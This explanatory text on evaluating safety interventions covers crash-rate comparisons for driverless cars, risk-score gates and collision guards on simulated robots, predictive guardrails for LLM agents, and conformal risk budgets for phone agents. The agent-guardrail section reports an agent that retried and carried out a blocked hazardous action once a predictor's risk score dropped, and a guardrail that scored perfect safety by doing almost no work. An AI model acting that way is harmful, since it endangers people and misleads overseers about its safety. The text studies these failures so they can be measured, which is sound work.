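*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) directly compares the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. It reports that Waymo cars without a driver had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by car insurers.

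The main obstacle was that the two sets of records cover different crashes. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles even when nobody would call the police, while the records for human drivers contain only crashes that police reported. The researchers read the written accounts of the driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Across all highly automated vehicles, including those with a person at the wheel, 22% of crash involvements were or may have been police-reportable.

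Without this step, the comparison could have made Waymo's driverless cars look more dangerous than human drivers instead of safer. If the 22% also applied to Waymo's cars, their rate for all reported crashes would be 0.32 / 0.22, or about 1.45 times the human rate for police-reported crashes.

The two counts are still not fully equivalent after the recoding, because people do not report every crash that a reasonable person would. According to *Simulating the Unseen*, police records miss 30 to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. These missing crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, so the true difference may be larger than 68%. Teoh and colleagues say that coding written accounts is unsustainable as the number of driverless cars grows, and they recommend better national data on crashes and mileage.

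The result also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A single count of short TTCs between following vehicles would combine the two types, even though the driverless car controls the braking of the rear vehicle only in the first.

If human drivers have four police-reported crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 68% fewer, the fleet has 1.28 per million miles. Under the formula from *Simulating the Unseen*, estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% requires 100 crashes, or about 78 million miles of driving.

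Death rates take far longer to measure. The paper gives the US rate for 2023 as 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cover about 790 million miles before ten people died, and the estimated death rate would still have a relative error of 32%. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 240 million miles before the upper end of its 95% interval fell below the human rate. If the company changed the driving software halfway through, the earlier miles would be data on the old version.

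## Acting on the risk score: a tracking robot and AI agent guardrails

When a robot acts on a classifier's warnings, its policy changes, and the proxy label may no longer track real harm. The Prentice criterion addresses this problem. A warning may also come too late, or the response to it may cause a different accident. To find out whether warnings help, a developer needs a closed-loop test, which lets the warnings change what the system does and measures the results.

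### A robot that follows people

Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran such a test on a simulated robot that has to follow a person picked out by a written description. In the setting they call distracted tracking, the scene also contains people who look and move like the target. Lyu and colleagues had first trained the robot with reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate from 41.4% to 44.0% of episodes but also raised its collision rate from 11.0% to 13.8%. They attribute the extra collisions to the robot following its target for longer, which gives it more chances to hit something.

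To reduce the collisions, they added a small neural network that scores the risk at every step. Its 84 inputs include the positions of people in the camera image, how clearly the target stands out from the next-best match, and the movement the robot is about to make. When the score reaches 0.868, a gate cuts the robot's forward speed to a quarter and its sideways speed to 60%. The gate doesn't change turning or reversing, so the robot keeps facing its target while it slows. After recalibration, a score of 0.868 corresponds to a risk of only about 11%, so the score itself is not a probability.

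The paper describes the training labels in two incompatible ways. In the main text, only steps within a fixed window before a collision are positive, while in an appendix, every step of a collision episode is. A classifier would learn different things from the two rules, but the closed-loop result is a direct count of collisions, so it does not depend on which description is right.

Lyu and colleagues tested the gate on five separately trained versions of the robot, with 1,380 episodes each. The average collision rate fell from 13.8% to 9.8%, and the success rate rose from 44.0% to 46.0%. Per 1,380 episodes, the gate slowed the robot in about 430 and reduced collisions by about 55. The robot lost its target in 13 more episodes, but 41 more ended normally, so it did not avoid collisions mainly by losing the target.

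### What the controls rule out

A slower robot is less likely to hit anything, so a fall in collisions does not prove that the risk score was useful. Lyu and colleagues compared the gate with five other ways of slowing the robot.

| Intervention | Steps affected | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| Gate | 1.6% | 46.0% | 9.8% |
| Slight slowdown at every step | 100% | 43.4% | 13.7% |
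| Gate's slowdown at random steps | 1.6% | 44.0% | 13.7% |
| Gate's score, delayed by 37 steps | 0.8% | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| Gate's slowdown at every step | 100% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Gate's slowdown when the target seems near | 1.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% |

The last two rows come from a later evaluation, in which the robot without a gate succeeded in 43.5% of episodes and collided in 13.6%.

The slight slowdown reduces the robot's speed by the gate's average amount throughout the run. It left collisions almost unchanged, so the total amount of slowing can't explain the gate's effect on collisions.

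Applying the gate's full slowdown to the same number of randomly chosen steps had no effect either, so occasional hard braking is not enough. But random triggers also spread the slow steps over most episodes, whereas the gate concentrates them in 31% of episodes, with five or six in each.

The delayed score keeps this clustering but changes the timing. If slowing for several steps anywhere in a dangerous episode were enough, the delayed gate should have helped, but it didn't. However, the delayed gate fired only half as often as the real one, probably because some episodes ended before the delayed warning arrived, so this control is weaker than it looks.

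Applying the full slowdown at every step more than halved the collision rate, but the robot then almost never kept up with its target. A developer who reported only collisions would have ranked this robot above the one with the gate.

The last control replaces the risk score with a rule that slows the robot when it estimates that its target is very close. Collisions fell by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 0.1. Distance alone therefore explains little of the gate's effect, at least with this rule and this threshold.

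### Testing the same robot twice

When Lyu and colleagues reran an unchanged policy, the same episode ended the same way only 75% to 78% of the time, and the collision rate moved by up to 1.4 points. They therefore ran the robot with and without the gate at the same time on the same machines. They also ran "null pairs", in which neither robot had a gate. The gate reduced collisions by 3.8 points (95% interval 2.9 to 4.7). The difference within null pairs was 0.3 points, with an interval that included zero, which rules out drift in the test itself as the cause of the reduction.

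The same check overturned two other results. One was in ambiguity tracking, where the robot gets vaguer instructions. Lyu and colleagues trained a separate network for this setting, with a prediction horizon of 20 steps for collisions and 40 steps for losing the target or failing. The gate subtracted 0.35 times the lost-target score from the collision score, which made it less likely to slow a robot that was about to lose its target. The gate first seemed to reduce collisions by 0.6 points, but in the simultaneous test the reduction was 0.06 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.65 to a rise of 0.51.

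Lyu and colleagues state that this network's training and test data came from the same set of episodes. Such overlap usually inflates a classifier's test results, but the gate still had no measurable effect.

The network for distracted tracking had a similar problem because it had trained on other policies' runs of about 80% of the evaluation episodes. On the 281 episodes left out of training, the gate reduced collisions by 4.1 points (2.2 to 6.3), so memorised episodes do not explain the reduction. The success rate on these episodes rose by only 0.07 points (−2.4 to +2.6). The researchers had used the same episodes to choose the gate's threshold, so they were not entirely new.

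The other overturned result suggests that a similar AUROC doesn't guarantee a similar reduction in collisions. In the main experiment, the robot received people's exact positions and the target's identity from the simulator. Lyu and colleagues replaced this information with the output of an ordinary person detector and retrained the network. Its AUROC on held-out episodes was 0.690, compared with 0.713 for the original. The new gate first appeared to reduce collisions by 1.1 points (p = 0.004), but in the simultaneous test the reduction was 0.2 points, no larger than the difference between identical robots.

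Although the two classifiers had nearly the same AUROC, one prevented over a quarter of collisions and the other had no measurable effect. This is possibly because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the gate acts only on about the top 2% of scores. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, differed more (0.146 for the original network and 0.112 for the new one).

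### An unusually good threshold

Lyu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.868 because it gave the fewest collisions on a set of tuning episodes without lowering the success rate. They then tested four nearby values on all five robots.

| Threshold | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.85 | 44.1% | 13.0% |
| 0.868 | 46.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.88 | 44.4% | 12.1% |
| 0.90 | 44.2% | 12.5% |

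The chosen threshold, 0.868, did far better than nearby thresholds, which is odd. Raising it to 0.88 should reduce the share of slowed steps only from 1.6% to 1.3%, but most of the benefit disappears. Luck in choosing the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because 0.868 gave similar reductions in two later evaluations.

This result may be due to a code change in May that altered the network's inputs. After the change, the gate fired on only 0.18% of steps until the researchers restored the old calculation. If the other thresholds ran on the altered code, their gates would have had almost no effect. The paper uses the recorded scores of one run to estimate how often each threshold would fire, so its estimates can't show whether the code change caused the result. Rerunning all five thresholds at the same time would show whether it did.

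The size of the effect also depends on how the simulator defines a collision. With three other settings for the robot's footprint, the gate reduced collisions by 0.7, 1.0 and 2.2 points instead of 4.0. The two smallest reductions are no larger than the differences between reruns of an unchanged robot.

### Fewer collisions without standing still

A robot can avoid every collision by staying still. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) checked for this when testing a collision guard on robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The guard is a fixed rule that uses no training data. It blocks a forward step if depth cameras show that the step would leave less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the robot has already got stuck trying the same step from the same place. After blocking a step, the guard looks for a clear direction, turns the robot, tries one step and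 returns control to the navigation program.

Pham and colleagues ran five navigation programs with and without the guard on the same 1,839 episodes. In these tests, a robot stayed in place when it hit an obstacle instead of sliding along it. The guard reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points. For one program, ETP-R1, the guard turned 173 failures into successes but also turned 46 successes into failures.

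To check whether the robots had merely stopped moving, the researchers counted episodes in which 40 consecutive actions left the robot less than half a metre from where it was before them. The share of such episodes fell from 29.0% to 15.3% for ETP-R1, and also fell for the other four programs. Counting repeated failed steps would have been a poor check because the guard blocks those steps by design, so the count would have dropped to zero even if the robot had made no progress.

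The guard cut ETP-R1's collision steps from 18.1 to 3.2 per episode, but its separate collisions stayed at about 2.6. For another program, OmniNav, separate collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.3. The guard had largely replaced long pushes against an obstacle with several short touches. This helps if the danger is a motor overheating against a wall, but not if each touch could break something.

The guard's two sources of information helped in different ways that their AUROCs did not show. For ETP-R1, the memory of places where the robot had got stuck predicted a collision within the next three actions with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the depth cameras. A guard that used only the memory cut collision steps from 18.1 to 4.4 per episode, while one that used only the depth cameras cut them to 13.2. But the memory predicts repeat collisions in the same place well and can't predict the first,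 so using it alone left the share of episodes with a successful, collision-free run at 29.1%, the same as with no guard. Using the depth cameras alone raised that share to 39.2%.

When the simulator let the robots slide along obstacles, as most published tests do, the guard barely changed success rates. Collision-free successes still rose by 4 to 12 points for the four programs tested, so the benefit did not come only from freeing stuck robots. However, Pham and colleagues point out that their collision flag does not record force or damage, and that the simulated buildings contain no moving people.

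### Warnings for AI agents

Software agents can respond to a warning in more ways than a wheeled robot can, including by ignoring it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* examines guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. The two test environments are HarnessAudit, which contains digital work tasks with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use, and IS-Bench, which contains simulated household tasks.

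The study compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents that had to pass a check that blocked actions predicted to be risky and required a new proposal. The table shows the effect of adding the compulsory check for four language models. Scores for work tasks run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of household runs that completed the task and passed every safety check.

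| Agent's model | Safety at work | Completion at work | Safe success at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check improved safety at work for all four models, although completion fell for three of them. At home, only Gemini clearly benefited. GPT-5.6-Terra's small loss depends on how runs of undetermined safety are counted. The table counts them against the agent, but if we leave them out, Terra's safe success rises from 29.4% to 31.6%. Agents with the check also used about six times as many tokens (units of text) per work task as agents without predictions.

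Optional predictions had much less effect, changing safety in work runs by between −3.4 and +2.6 points, partly because agents often did not ask for them. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of work runs and at most 16% of household runs. In work runs, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%.

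Poor predictions are one reason for the weak results. The study tested seven predictors on recorded runs, and many had high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. Several became much worse at finding risky actions beyond the first step. Predictors were also worse at identifying which rule an action would break when they did not receive the rules for the specific task.

To test whether better predictions would solve the problem, the researchers replaced the predictions with real results. They copied the agent's current situation into a sandbox, carried out the proposed action there and reported what happened. With Gemini, safety at work rose from 72.2 with ordinary predictions to 82.4. With Qwen and GLM, it fell by 0.4 and 0.7 points. Prediction errors seem to have limited Gemini's guardrail but not the other two. The sandbox tests one action at a time, so it can miss an action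 that causes trouble only several steps later.

The agents also misused predictions. In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the strip had no working switch in the simulator. The agent tried to switch it off, failed, and proposed pouring again. This time the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water, and the run failed its safety check.

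Another experiment replaced the explanation in the predictions with irrelevant sentences. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. This shows that the safety gain did not require the explanation. But the check still received the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so it could block the same kinds of action as before. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that safety gains do not require faithful use of the prediction.

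A stronger test also reverses the verdict, so that the guardrail blocks actions the predictor rated safe and allows those it rated risky. In this test, Gemini got a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. Like the robot that slowed at every step, it scored well on safety because it did hardly any of its work.

### Outcomes that an intervention hides

When an intervention works, we can't observe what would have happened without it, as with the emergency brake in the first section. Suppose a classifier flags 100 runs of a delivery robot. An operator stops 80 of them and lets 20 continue, and 2 of the 20 collide. The observed collision rate is 10%, but the 80 stopped runs might have collided at a different rate if they had continued.

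The operator may have stopped the runs that looked most dangerous, and then more than 10% of the stopped runs would have ended in a collision. Or the other 20 runs may have been moving too fast to stop in time, and then the stopped runs were probably safer. Without further information, the number of flagged runs that would have collided could be anywhere from 2 to 82. If the developer records every stopped run as harmless, precision appears to be 2%, and a classifier retrained on those labels will learn that the situations it used to flag are safe.

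Lyu and colleagues report AUROCs for their deployed classifier, such as 0.81 for collisions within 20 steps. They computed these from runs with the gate switched on, so a correct warning that prevented a collision counts as a false alarm. This probably makes the classifier look worse than it is.

One solution is to choose at random which flagged runs continue. The 10% is then an unbiased estimate for all 100, although with only 20 runs its 95% interval extends from 1% to 32%. This is too dangerous to do with a real robot near people, but it is harmless in a simulator.

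A better option in a simulator is to save the state at each intervention and later replay the run from there without intervening. Suppose the developer replays each of the 80 stopped runs ten times, and 280 of the 800 replays (35%) end in a collision. About 28 of the stopped runs would then have collided without the intervention. Adding the 2 observed collisions gives 30 out of 100, three times the original estimate. If no stopped robot collided despite the intervention, the interventions prevented about 28 collisions and stopped about 52 runs unnecessarily.

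Ten replays are better than one because the same starting state can lead to different endings, as the reruns of the tracking robot showed. The saved state must also be complete, including the speed of every moving object, the internal memory of the robot's control program and the plans of any simulated pedestrians. If the developer restores only positions, the replay starts from a different situation.

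Replays show only what the robot would have done from the moment of the intervention. Earlier interventions may already have changed the run, so replays don't show how often an unguarded robot would have reached that moment. To measure the guard's total effect, a developer has to compare complete runs with and without it, as both robot studies did.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some developers set the threshold with a method that guarantees a limit on the rate of harmful actions. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that operate a phone. Before each tap or swipe, a classifier gives the proposed action a risk score s. The system carries out the action if s is no higher than the threshold τ. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

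The user chooses a risk budget α, for example 1%. The developer then needs n calibration actions that played no part in training, each with a score $s_i$ and a label $\ell_i$ that is 1 if the action is harmful. The threshold is the largest τ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \, \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\} + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The sum counts harmful actions that CORA would have carried out. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next action is also harmful and CORA carries it out. With n = 999 and α = 1%, at most nine harmful calibration actions may score at or below the threshold. With fewer than 99 calibration actions, no threshold satisfies the formula, even if none of the actions are harmful.

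The guarantee is that

$$\Pr(\text{the next proposed action is harmful and CORA carries it out}) \le \alpha$$

CORA's budget applies to the harmful actions it carries out as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues instead describe a budget of 1% as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and CORA carries out 200 of them, 10 of which are harmful. The harmful actions are 1% of those proposed, which meets the budget, but 5% of those carried out. The difference is greatest when the system blocks most proposals.

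The limit is also per action, not per task. If each task takes 50 actions, a 1% limit allows an average of 0.5 harmful actions per task, so up to half of all tasks could include one.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration actions and the next action are equally likely to have occurred in any order. An app update can break this assumption by changing the screens the agent sees. The guard can also break it, because an agent may respond to a blocked action by trying a route that never appeared in the calibration data. CORA can give more weight to calibration actions from apps that are more common in use, but this corrects only for differences the developer has measured. CORA also uses separate tasks and episodes for training, calibration and testing, for the reasons given in the section on splitting data.

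A guard can meet its budget without making the agent safer. If only 3% of proposed actions are harmful, a system with a 5% budget can carry out all the harmful ones. On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, CORA handled far more tasks correctly than AutoGLM, a phone agent without a guard (79.8% versus 44.4%), but its harm rate was higher (4.37% versus 3.58%).

The guarantee also covers only harm as the labels define it. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, labels depend on the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but not on what happened later. An action that looks harmless but exposes a private photo three screens later would get the label 0. It would not count towards the risk budget if the calibration labels followed the same rule.

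A simpler limit applies when a test produces no bad events at all. If each of n independent episodes has a probability p of a collision, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 episodes without a collision, the limit is about 0.3%. A fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could still have three collisions a day. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 collision-free episodes.

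The episodes must be independent. If they are repeated runs of only 20 layouts, the limit may be close to 14%, the exact limit for 20 independent episodes. The episodes must also represent the conditions in which the robot will work. If the simulator contains walls but no pedestrians, 1,000 episodes without a collision put an upper limit of 0.3% on the robot's rate of hitting walls but no limit on its rate of hitting people.
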